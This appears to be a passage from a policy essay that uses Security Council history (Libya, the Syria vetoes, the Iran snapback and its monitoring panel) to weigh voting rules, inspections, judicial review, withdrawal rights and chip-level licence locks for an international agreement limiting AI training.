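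Resolution 1973, adopted in March 2011, let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. The United States, France and Britain began air strikes two days later, and NATO took command at the end of the month. The bombing continued after the threat to Benghazi had passed. NATO aircraft hit command centres and troops far from the original front, France dropped weapons to the rebels, and the campaign ended only after rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

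Russia, China, South Africa and others accused NATO of using a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow Libya's government. South Africa had voted for the resolution that created the mandate. In April 2011, the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. In 2016, a British parliamentary committee concluded that the operation had drifted into regime change.

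NATO's defenders argue that Gaddafi's army was still shelling towns such as Misrata, and that civilians would have remained in danger as long as it could fight. The phrase "all necessary measures" leaves room for that argument, but much less room for refusing to explore the ceasefire the African Union was trying to arrange. The abstainers had limited the kind of force states could use, but the resolution had no end date and did not specify who would judge when civilians were safe.

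Brazil tried to close that gap in November 2011 by circulating a proposal called "responsibility while protecting", a response to the doctrine that other states have a responsibility to protect people from mass atrocities. States would have to try peaceful means first. Any use of force would have to stay within its mandate and do less harm than it prevented. The Council would monitor how states carried out its decisions and hold them to account.

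Western governments suspected that these conditions would make intervention too slow, and Brazil soon stopped pushing the idea. The proposal was weakest at its last step, because a Council that found NATO had gone too far would still have needed American, British and French consent to restrain it. A time limit would have given skeptical members more control, because NATO would have needed their consent to continue after it expired.

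### Whether Libya caused the vetoes on Syria

Russia and China vetoed a draft condemning Syria's repression of protesters in October 2011, then two more in February and July 2012. The Russian delegate said in October that the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained on the same draft, probably partly because of anger over Libya. Since 2011 the Council has not authorised another military campaign against a sitting government.

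The fear of repeating Libya had some basis, even though none of the three drafts authorised force. The Council had moved from sanctions to air strikes there within three weeks, so a government that wanted to prevent air strikes had a reason to block milder measures too.

There is also good evidence that Russia would have vetoed the Syria drafts even without the Libya intervention. Syria bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval base, so Russia had much more to protect there than in Libya. Russia and China had also jointly vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, years before NATO bombed Libya. The February 2012 draft on Syria expressly ruled out military action, but Russia and China still vetoed it. India and South Africa had moved to support the draft by then, which suggests that resentment over Libya did not decide their votes for long.

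The Council also continued to authorise force elsewhere. In December 2012 Russia and China voted for an African force in Mali, whose government had asked for help. The Libya intervention probably made the Syrian vetoes easier to defend and won them some early sympathy, but Russia's interests in Syria mattered more. The loss of trust was still harmful, because governments that doubt how others will use a mandate have good reason to refuse one.

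### How snapback reverses the vote

In 2015 negotiators found a way past the veto that needed neither an absence nor a fresh bargain. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The parties therefore agreed on a reversed vote, under which a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out this procedure, known as snapback:

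1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Council members have ten days to propose a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the complaint.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.
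5. If the complainant reports before then that the problem is solved, the sanctions stay lifted.

Keeping the sanctions on Iran lifted takes a resolution with nine votes and no veto. Russia cannot protect Iran by vetoing the resolution, because defeating it restores the sanctions. In principle, France could complain about Iran and then veto the resolution, and the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members wanted them to stay lifted.

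No inspector or judge has to confirm the complaint that triggers snapback. The Council promised only to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. A false complaint can therefore trigger snapback against the accused state.

Russia and China accepted this in 2015 for a procedure aimed at Iran, not at themselves. The text also reassured anyone worried about the procedure's wider use by ending the whole arrangement ten years after the deal took effect and stating that the deal's provisions set no precedent for other states.

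Snapback also brings back all the old sanctions at once, and Iran announced in advance that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Using snapback would probably destroy the agreement it was meant to protect, so the parties had reason to tolerate a good deal of cheating first. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019. But the Europeans did not complain until August 2025, less than two months before the procedure expired.

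### The American attempt in 2020

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the deal. In a letter to the Council (United Nations, 2020), it argued that resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a "fixed right" to complain. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that a state could not enforce a deal it had abandoned, and the Council's president declined to start the procedure.

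The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government applied them. The American case was defensible on a literal reading of the resolution. It failed because sanctions depend on other governments to carry them out, and those governments thought the complaint was an abuse.

### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, complained to the Security Council on 28 August 2025. Iran had enriched uranium beyond the deal's limits and restricted inspections, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. No member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so South Korea, as the Council's president, put one forward on 8 September (Security Council Report, *What's In Blue*, 2025).

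The resolution failed on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. It was five votes short, so the Western vetoes made no difference. The reversed vote changed the result, because Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if the same nine states had proposed them in the ordinary way.

The deadline also gave the Europeans something to bargain with. They offered to extend the arrangement if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Russia and China considered this enough and proposed a six-month extension. France replied that Iran had still not been open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution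 Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The extension failed on 26 September by the same 4–9–2 vote, and the sanctions returned the next day.

Russia did not accept that the sanctions had returned. Its delegate told the Council after the vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China argue that the three European states had no valid grounds to start the procedure because they had broken the deal themselves, and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The European states reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

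The resolution's text favours the Europeans on the expiry date, because it cancels the expiry after ten years if the old sanctions have already returned. The remaining dispute is whether the complaint was valid. The resolution requires only that a participant *believe* there has been a serious breach, and it does not test the complainant's own conduct. Russia and China reasonably object that this is a poor way to judge anyone, but they voted for it in 2015.

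### Sanctions without monitors

UN staff treat the sanctions on Iran as in force. They restored the list of sanctioned people and companies and the website of the 1737 Committee, the Council committee that oversees the sanctions, as described in the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Tehran and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). The European Union and the United Kingdom restored their own matching sanctions within days.

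Russia and China have not stopped any of this, but they have disabled the machinery for checking it. The committee should have a chair and a panel of independent experts who investigate violations. Council members have to agree on both, and one refusal is enough. The results by late 2026 were:

- The committee had no chair all year and could not do any work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).
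- In March the United States, then the Council's president, took over the chair's duties and drafted a report. Russia and China opposed the report and blocked the Council's programme of work for the month.
- The UN Secretariat proposed eight experts in April. Russia and China rejected all of them, so the panel never sat.
- On 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members had voted for it, as Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reported.

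The committee still exists because its mandate has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The panel's mandate, however, had to be renewed every year by an ordinary vote, which could be vetoed. The 2015 negotiators had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the panel that would monitor them.

Western governments say that Russia has something to hide. The British ambassador accused it of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine and of helping Iran evade sanctions. An independent panel could have investigated these accusations. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States has instead been seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. One precedent is the monitoring team that the United States and its allies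 set up after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024. A team drawn from one bloc can gather good evidence, but the other bloc can easily dismiss that evidence.

In June 2026, Liberia, an elected member of the Council, proposed a less partisan stopgap in which the Secretary-General's staff would report on the sanctions until the Council settled its dispute. The Council had not adopted the proposal by the time of the September veto.

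The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance either. In October 2026 the IAEA's director told the Council that Iran was still denying inspectors the access they needed to verify its nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The Bushehr power plant was the only exception. By then Iran was in a second war with Israel and the United States, so the effect of the sanctions cannot be separated from that of the bombing. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reports that in a letter of 2 December, Iran rejected even the Secretary-General's right to report on the resolution.

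A year later, the Secretariat and most of the Council hold that the sanctions bind every UN member, while two permanent members say the sanctions do not exist. This is a much better result than in 2020, when nearly everyone ignored the American claim. The wording of resolution 2231 was the same both times, but this time the complainants had stayed in the deal, had inspectors' reports to support them and had nine members of the Council on their side.

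### What a snapback for AI would need

States could adapt snapback to limits on AI. When they join, members might agree that exports of advanced chips to a country would stop 30 days after a complaint against it unless the council voted to continue them. China could not then veto an embargo on itself. But if the United States kept its veto in that vote, it could accuse China of a secret training run, block the motion to continue exports, and cut off Chinese industry's supply of these chips without having to prove the accusation.

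Taking the veto out of the vote would remove most of that danger. If a simple majority could have kept the sanctions lifted, the American complaint of 2020 would almost certainly have failed, while the European one of 2025 would still have succeeded. Requiring a finding from inspectors before the 30 days began would give the accused further protection. Neither change would help a country that could not win eight votes, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946.

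The penalty would also have to fit the breach. A six-month ban on new chip shipments would be easier to use against a small violation than an entire old sanctions regime, and would give the accused less reason to abandon the agreement.

### Haiti and Gaza in late 2025

Three days after the Iran sanctions returned, the Council authorised a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people for Haiti, replacing a struggling mission led by Kenyan police. A group of partner states, including the United States, directs the force. Russia and China complained that the mandate was vague but abstained rather than vetoing it. Haiti's government wanted the force, its neighbours supported it, and neither Russia nor China had an ally among the gangs.

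Gaza mattered more to Russia and China. In November 2025 the United States asked the Council to endorse President Trump's peace plan and an International Stabilization Force, which would answer to a "Board of Peace" that he would chair. Russia circulated a rival draft and objected that the Council would have almost no control over the force. But the Palestinian Authority and leading Arab and Muslim governments backed the American text, in which some of those governments had won a reference to a possible path to Palestinian statehood. A veto would have put Russia and China at odds with the countries they claimed to be defending, and both abstained.

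The Haiti mandate was initially set to last twelve months, and the Gaza mandate lasts until the end of 2027. These end dates let Russia and China reconsider their consent, which China could not do after 1990.

### What the cases jointly show

Methods of getting past a veto have worked best when a great power was protecting another state and cared only moderately about the outcome. Russia and China let NATO act against Gaddafi but not against Syria's government. The Council has never authorised force against a state that held a veto. Suez is the nearest example of enforcement against permanent members, and there Britain gave way to the United States, its most powerful ally, which could damage its currency. These methods might help an AI agreement deal with a hidden data centre in a small country whose patron was willing to allow enforcement, but they are unlikely to stop the United States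 or China.

The states that supplied the troops also kept control of them, and in Korea and Libya they ended up pursuing aims that some Council members had never agreed to. An end date guards against this, but it gives any permanent member another chance to use its veto, which is how Russia and China shut down the Iran panel. An AI agreement could let permission to use force lapse after a few months unless its council renewed it, while inspectors kept working unless the council voted to remove them. A blocking vote would then end a military campaign but could not stop inspections.

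The losing side has usually learned from each defeat. The Soviet Union never boycotted the Council again, and Russia cited the intervention in Libya to argue against even mild draft resolutions on Syria. After Russia and China failed to stop snapback, they withheld their consent from every later step that needed it. An outvoted AI power could do the same by refusing to approve inspectors, budgets or a new director. Drafters would have to specify in advance how to make each of those decisions when a great power stops cooperating.

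A reversed vote, in which sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, is easier to negotiate before anyone is accused of a violation. Russia and China accepted one in 2015 as part of a deal they wanted, and they would not have agreed to it in the middle of a dispute. But those sanctions were on Iran, and no permanent member has yet accepted a reversed vote on sanctions against itself.

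## Voting rules that protect a minority bloc

A bloc that expects to lose votes mainly needs assurance that its rivals cannot easily convict it of something it has not done, and it may not need a full veto for that. Drafters can raise the majority needed for a conviction, count the votes of some groups of states separately, or let a minority start an inspection. They can also add appeals to judges, expiry dates and a right to leave. Most of these safeguards protect guilty states as well as innocent ones, so it helps to work out how much protection each one gives and what its drawbacks are.

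### A council with two blocs

Suppose a council of 15 must decide whether a state has broken the limits on AI training. Bloc A has five members, bloc B has four, and six members are unaligned. The accuser's bloc always votes to convict, and the accused's bloc always votes to acquit. The unaligned members judge the evidence but make mistakes. Each votes to convict with probability 0.3 if the charge is false and 0.8 if it is true, independently of the others.

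When A accuses B under simple majority rule, A needs eight votes and starts with five, so it has to win over at least three of the six unaligned members. For a false charge, the chance of that is one minus the chances of winning over none, exactly one and exactly two:

1 − 0.7^6 − (6 × 0.3 × 0.7^5) − (15 × 0.3^2 × 0.7^4) ≈ 0.256

(There are six ways to choose one member out of six, and 15 ways to choose two.) A false charge against B therefore succeeds about a quarter of the time. Putting 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.3 and 0.7 gives the figure for a true charge, 98.3%. The same method fills in the rest of the table:

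| Accusation | Votes required | Unaligned votes needed | False charges that succeed | True charges that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accuses B | 8 (simple majority) | 3 of 6 | 25.6% | 98.3% |
| A accuses B | 9 | 4 of 6 | 7.0% | 90.1% |
| A accuses B | 10 (two thirds) | 5 of 6 | 1.1% | 65.5% |
| B accuses A | 8 (simple majority) | 4 of 6 | 7.0% | 90.1% |
| B accuses A | 9 | 5 of 6 | 1.1% | 65.5% |
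| B accuses A | 10 (two thirds) | 6 of 6 | 0.07% | 26.2% |

A two-thirds rule protects B very well against false charges, but it also lets B escape about a third of the true ones. Requiring nine votes gives B most of that protection and lets it escape far fewer true charges.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If A brings as many false charges as true ones, eight votes are better than nine or ten when a missed breach is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful conviction. Ten is the best of these three thresholds when a wrongful conviction is more than about four times as bad as a missed breach, and nine is best in between. A government that shares MIRI's fears would therefore keep the threshold at eight, while one that thinks the danger from AI is remote might insist on ten.

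The table also shows how much A gains from its one extra seat. Under simple majority rule, a false charge succeeds against B more than three times as often as against A. A higher threshold makes the imbalance worse. Under the two-thirds rule, B must win over every unaligned member to convict A, so about three-quarters of its true charges against A fail. The two-thirds rule would therefore protect A more than B, although B would probably be the bloc asking for it. If A had one more seat, it could block every conviction under this rule by itself, because the other nine members could not reach the required ten votes.

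Because the thresholds in the example are fixed numbers, an unaligned member that abstains helps the accused. Many treaties instead count only the members that vote. Under that rule, if three unaligned members abstained and the other three sided with A, A would win by eight votes to four, which is two thirds of those voting. Many states do not vote in such disputes. In November 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 30 to reject a draft that Russia's side supported, according to The Moscow Times (2018), and the remaining 81 were absent or abstained.

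### When votes move together

The example assumes that the unaligned members make their mistakes independently. Real governments read the same intelligence reports and borrow from the same lenders, so they may well make the same mistake.

In the extreme case, all six always vote alike. A false charge by A then gets either five votes or eleven, and it succeeds 30% of the time whether the council requires eight votes, nine or ten. Raising the threshold gives no protection until it reaches twelve, which gives B a veto. Even if the six vote alike only a fifth of the time, false charges by A succeed under the two-thirds rule in 6.9% of cases instead of 1.1%.

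Money is one reason votes might move together. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared developing countries' aid during their two-year terms on the Council with their aid at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid was 59% higher while a country was a member. There was an increase of nearly 170% in the years when the Council was most in the news, and almost no increase in the quietest years.

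Aid rose in the year a country won election and fell back to about its old level soon after it left. This timing makes it less likely that the country received more aid because membership drew attention to its needs, or because its influence was growing anyway. Countries also campaign for seats years ahead, so they could not have known whether they would serve during a crisis. Development aid from the United Nations rose by 8%, and most of that increase seems to have come from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which Washington has long had great influence.

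*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) later linked the money to votes by recording how every member voted on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Elected members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42% more American aid, and about 51% more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members that broke with the United States even once got no significant increase, although for World Bank loans the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

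Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States tends to reward friendly countries openly and less friendly ones through international lenders, where American voters are less likely to notice. By the time Ecuador joined the Council in 1991, its government had distanced itself from the United States, and American aid to the country fell. But World Bank lending to Ecuador rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, and was still $173 million in 1991.

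Neither study shows that a payment changed a vote, because nobody knows how the same government would have voted without it. Dreher and colleagues also concede that an unmeasured factor might explain part of the pattern. But even if the United States mostly rewarded countries that already agreed with it, other countries could see that disagreeing meant receiving less money.

An AI council without vetoes might attract more of this money, since each member's vote would carry more power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that each elected member of the Security Council has less than 0.2% of the formal voting power, because the vetoes leave so little to the others. On a council of 15 with equal votes and no vetoes, each member would have 6.7%.

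A high threshold makes it harder to buy a conviction. If A secures two of the six unaligned votes in the example, its false charges succeed 76% of the time under simple majority rule but 8% under the two-thirds rule.

A high threshold also makes it cheaper to buy an acquittal. Under simple majority rule, B has to keep four unaligned members from voting to convict it. Under the two-thirds rule, B needs only two, and A, which has an extra seat, needs only one. The two-thirds rule would therefore help a rich state that expected to be guilty at least as much as it would help a poor state that expected false charges.

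A secret ballot might help, since a buyer could not check that it had received the vote it paid for, but it would also keep citizens from seeing how their own government voted.

### Counting groups of states separately

B could ask for a concurrent majority, under which a decision needs an overall majority and must not be rejected by any of several defined groups. If the groups are the blocs, this restores the veto. All four members of B vote against any charge against B, so every such charge fails, true or false, and the same happens with charges against A. Some disloyalty within the bloc would change little. If each member of B refused to oppose a true charge 20% of the time, at least two of the four would refuse in only 18% of cases, and the charge would still fail in the rest.

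Existing concurrent majorities work partly because they group states by economic interest instead of by alliance. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a council of 36. Under the 1994 *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it consists of:

- four large consumers or importers of the minerals
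- four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining
- four major exporters that mine the same minerals on land
- six developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states
- eighteen members chosen to balance the world's regions

The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries among the remaining 24 members form a fourth. When consensus fails, a substantive decision needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three of the four investors can therefore stop a decision that all 33 other members want. A state that qualifies for several groups must choose one, so it cannot vote in two chambers.

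An AI council could have a similar chamber for the four states with the most AI computing power. The United States and China would probably both belong to it, and each would need the votes of two of the other three members to block a decision. That is weaker than a veto, and the United States might find the extra votes more easily than China would. Chambers also might not be enough to persuade a great power to join. The seabed agreement guaranteed the world's largest economy a place in the consumers' chamber if it wanted one, but the United States signed the agreement and did not ratify it.

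The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, protects its donors and recipients with a double majority. Of its 32 council members, 16 come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The rules of procedure published by GEF (2024) require consensus where possible. If a member insists on a formal vote, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that have given 60% of the money. The double majority was a compromise. The fund adopted its present structure in 1994 after developing countries demanded more democratic decisions than the World Bank's weighted voting allowed, according to IISD's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

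For an AI agreement, the second count might use computing power instead of money. Any state with more than 40% of the world's AI chips could then veto decisions alone, and the United States probably has that many. The fund's procedure would also be much too slow for enforcement. Members can vote on a written motion only at the meeting after the one where the council receives it, and the council normally meets twice a year.

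The idea would work better if the *unaligned* members' votes were counted separately. Suppose a conviction needs eight votes overall, including at least four from the six unaligned members. False charges then succeed 7.0% of the time and true ones 90.1%, whichever bloc makes the accusation. A's extra seat no longer helps it, and neither bloc has a veto.

Deciding which states are unaligned would be the hard part, because each bloc would try to get friendly states into that group, and alliances change. Anyone who wanted to buy a verdict would also know which six governments to approach.

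### Letting a minority start an inspection

A wrongful inspection does less harm than a wrongful conviction. The state may lose some secrets and working time, but nobody shuts down its data centres. A treaty can therefore set a low voting threshold for starting an inspection and a high one for a conviction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects a minority by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, a reversed vote like the one snapback uses for sanctions. Any member may request an inspection from the organisation's Director-General, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The council then has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank, so stopping an inspection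 takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that requests an inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so 22 members can block it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Negotiators raised the threshold from a simple majority of 26 late in the 1996 talks, largely to satisfy China. The treaty still did not enter into force, because China and the United States signed it but did not ratify it.

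In the council of 15, a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection would take 12 members. A's five members will not vote to stop A's own request, so at most ten members would. At most 11 would vote to stop a request by B. Every request by either bloc would therefore go ahead, even if it was groundless. Under the test-ban treaty's proportion, an inspection would instead need nine votes in favour. If unaligned members judge requests as they judge charges, A could inspect B on 90.1% of its well-founded suspicions, but B could inspect A on only 65.5% (see table).

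The reversed vote clearly helps a minority bloc that wants to inspect a rival, but it hurts the bloc when a rival wants to inspect it. The rival could use inspections to harass the bloc or spy on it. An annual limit like the one in MIRI's September draft would help reduce this risk, as would giving the host some control over which rooms and files inspectors see.

The chemical weapons rule has not faced a real test, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats a question from the disarmament expert Paul Walker, who asked after the American-led missile strikes of April 2018 why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to bomb them. A government in that position may decline to use even an easy procedure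 because it does not want to reveal its intelligence, or to risk inspectors arriving after the evidence has gone.

If states used inspections, these could improve the later vote on guilt more than any change of threshold. Suppose that after a visit each unaligned member supports a false charge with probability 0.1 and a true one with probability 0.95. Under simple majority rule, A would convict B on 1.6% of false charges and almost all true ones, while B would convict A on 0.1% of false charges and 99.8% of true ones. A minority bloc might therefore gain more from good inspectors than from a two-thirds rule, provided that the unaligned members believed the inspectors' reports.

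### Review by judges

In the September draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council that convicts a state also makes the final decision on its complaint, and the draft provides no appeal to a court. Under the 1994 seabed agreement, by contrast, a dispute over the seabed council's rejection of a mining plan goes to the convention's dispute procedures, which include a chamber of specialist judges.

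The seabed rules also deal with a state that tries to stall a case by refusing to agree on judges. Some disputes go to a panel of three judges that both sides must approve. If they cannot agree, each side appoints one judge and the two sides choose the third together. If either fails to make an appointment, the president of the judges' chamber makes it instead. Such a rule would have prevented the kind of deadlock that left the Iran sanctions without a panel of experts.

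Judges also make mistakes, so suppose they overturn 80% of wrongful convictions and 10% of correct ones. Then 5.1% of A's false charges against B and 88.5% of its true ones would survive both a simple majority vote and the judges' review, which is close to the result of requiring nine votes. But if A has bought two of the unaligned votes and none of the judges, a nine-vote rule would let through about 35% of false charges, while a simple majority followed by review would let through about 15%.

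Review takes time, and a prohibited training run on a hidden cluster might finish before the judges ruled. The council could order an immediate pause and let the judges review it afterwards, since an innocent developer can resume a paused run. Irreversible measures, such as destroying chips, could wait for the ruling unless the danger was immediate.

Seabed judges also cannot replace the authority's policy choices with their own. A similar limit would suit an AI court. Its judges could decide whether a state trained a system above the ceiling but would have no special competence to set that ceiling.

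### Expiry dates and the right to leave

Suppose a conviction lapses after six months unless the council renews it by another simple majority. If the two votes were independent, 6.5% of A's false charges and 96.6% of its true ones would survive both. That is a higher share of true charges than under the two-thirds rule, but independence is unrealistic because the same governments would mostly vote the same way again unless there were new evidence or new members. The accused would also suffer the penalty for the first six months, even if the council then let it lapse.

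An expiry date can also apply to the whole agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a limit on training last for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions under which the parties could safely relax it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state that feared capture would at least know that a bad agreement would not bind it forever.

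But if renewal needs everyone's consent, any party could end the limits by vetoing renewal at the end of the fifth year. Finke suggests the agreement could instead name a smaller group of parties whose consent would be enough. He also warns that companies expecting the limits to end could use the last months to prepare for rapid development, and that lobbyists would know when to press governments.

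Many arms treaties rely on a right to withdraw instead. Finke proposes four months' notice for an AI agreement, compared with 12 months in the September draft. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a survey he cites require at least four months' notice.

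The right to leave lets an outvoted state limit its losses, and the threat of leaving may restrain the majority. The United States used this right to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Japan used it to end its participation in the Washington Naval Treaty when the minimum term allowed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed course before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Other governments still dispute whether that withdrawal was valid.

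A guilty state could also withdraw to escape a verdict. If the notice period were four months, a government could give notice as soon as inspectors asked to see a suspicious site, then finish its training run outside the agreement. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict, even if the notice period has run out. As a partial remedy, an AI agreement could likewise keep a state bound while a charge against it was pending. It would also need a deadline for deciding charges, or a hostile majority could trap a state by making one accusation after another.

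The threat of withdrawal protects strong states best. A government with its own chip factories could withdraw and continue its AI programme, so its threat is credible. A country that imports its chips would lose access to them under either of MIRI's drafts, so other members would have little reason to fear its departure.

### Chips that enforce the limits themselves

Some researchers hope to avoid votes on enforcement by building the limits into the hardware. In one common design, each AI chip contains a secure component that slows or stops the chip unless it holds a valid digital licence. The licence might allow a certain number of operations, or let the chip exchange data with only a small group of other chips, which would make a large training run impractical. Enforcement would then not depend on a council that could be bribed or a vote that a minority bloc could lose, and the same rule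 could apply to every country's chips.

Someone still has to issue the licences. Finke mentions proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. Suppose A, B and a neutral state each hold one key to every data centre. If a licence needs all three keys, either bloc can shut down the other's AI industry without proving anything. If it needs only two, A and the neutral state can keep A's chips running over B's objection. The neutral state then decides every dispute between the blocs, so both have a strong reason to pressure it.

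Someone also needs the power to change the rules as training methods improve. Under the September draft, a hostile majority of the council could use that power to slow down a rival's data centres without ever convicting it of a breach. The draft would let the agency verify how states use chips through mechanisms inside them, and restrict the chips' speed, the connections between them and the numerical precision of their calculations. Where no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The agency's staff would propose changes to these methods, and a majority of the council would approve them. The draft also allows different treatment for different sites, depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are.

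Requiring unanimity for changes would prevent that. Each great power could then veto new rules but not the enforcement of existing ones, because the chips would keep enforcing them. Given Maggi and Morelli's model, this may be the most defensible place for a veto. However, a single state could keep an outdated ceiling in place.

The parties could lessen that problem by agreeing on a schedule in advance. Chips could lower the ceiling on training compute by two-thirds a year, in line with MIRI's estimate of how fast training methods improve. Unless the parties agreed to stop, the ceiling would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two. If progress were faster or slower than estimated, any state that benefited from the error could refuse to correct the schedule.

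None of this is ready, and a government that owned the chips might break the lock. Governments would also have to trust whoever designed it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in chips it sold to China, and a chip built to enforce foreign licences would give them much better grounds for suspicion. The millions of chips already in use have no such lock, so inspectors would still have to visit data centres to check which chips were there.

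## Inspectors whom both sides can believe

An inspection can settle an accusation only if both sides believe the inspectors. The accused state's allies are usually the hardest to convince, because any doubt about the inspectors gives them a reason not to punish it. Accusers can be just as hard to convince when inspectors find nothing.

Under an AI agreement, rival states could inspect each other, an international organisation could hire its own inspectors, or the parties could invite nationals of third states with no stake in the dispute as inspectors.

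### Who inspects under past agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817, described in *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days searching the database for lessons about AI. One team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, *Who Watches?*) counted who does the inspecting.

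The team counted verification mechanisms, meaning provisions that let someone check a state's conduct instead of relying on its own reports. The database records whether the inspectors for each mechanism come from the parties, from a body the treaty created or from an existing outside organisation. It contains 99 such mechanisms in 31 agreements (the multilateral counts below follow from the team's percentages):

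| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An international body | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

Rivals in a two-party agreement nearly always inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to check what left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so neither government had to trust an outsider.

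International bodies become common when many states take part. They run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, but 9 of the 13 for investigating a suspected breach. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that this is because hundreds of states would struggle to organise inspections of one another, and because a neutral staff's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

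The counts support the point about organisation but cannot show whether anyone believed the findings. They record what treaties allow rather than what inspectors did, so an unused right counts as much as a daily inspection. A long treaty can also contain many mechanisms, so a few American-Soviet agreements may account for much of the bilateral total. Even the number of agreements is uncertain, because Andersson Sundén and his co-authors attribute the same 99 mechanisms to 33 treaties. The coding has no separate category for inspectors from third states.

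The sample also leaves out agreements without inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 agreements, nearly 40% of which have no oversight.

Politics may explain the pattern better than any advantage of one kind of inspector. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they check compliance. The American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties scored between 54 and 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The paper attributes the difference to Washington and Moscow being equally able to demand access from each other. If the United States and China were as evenly matched, they might accept inspections from each other that they would never accept from an organisation with 190 members.

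### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

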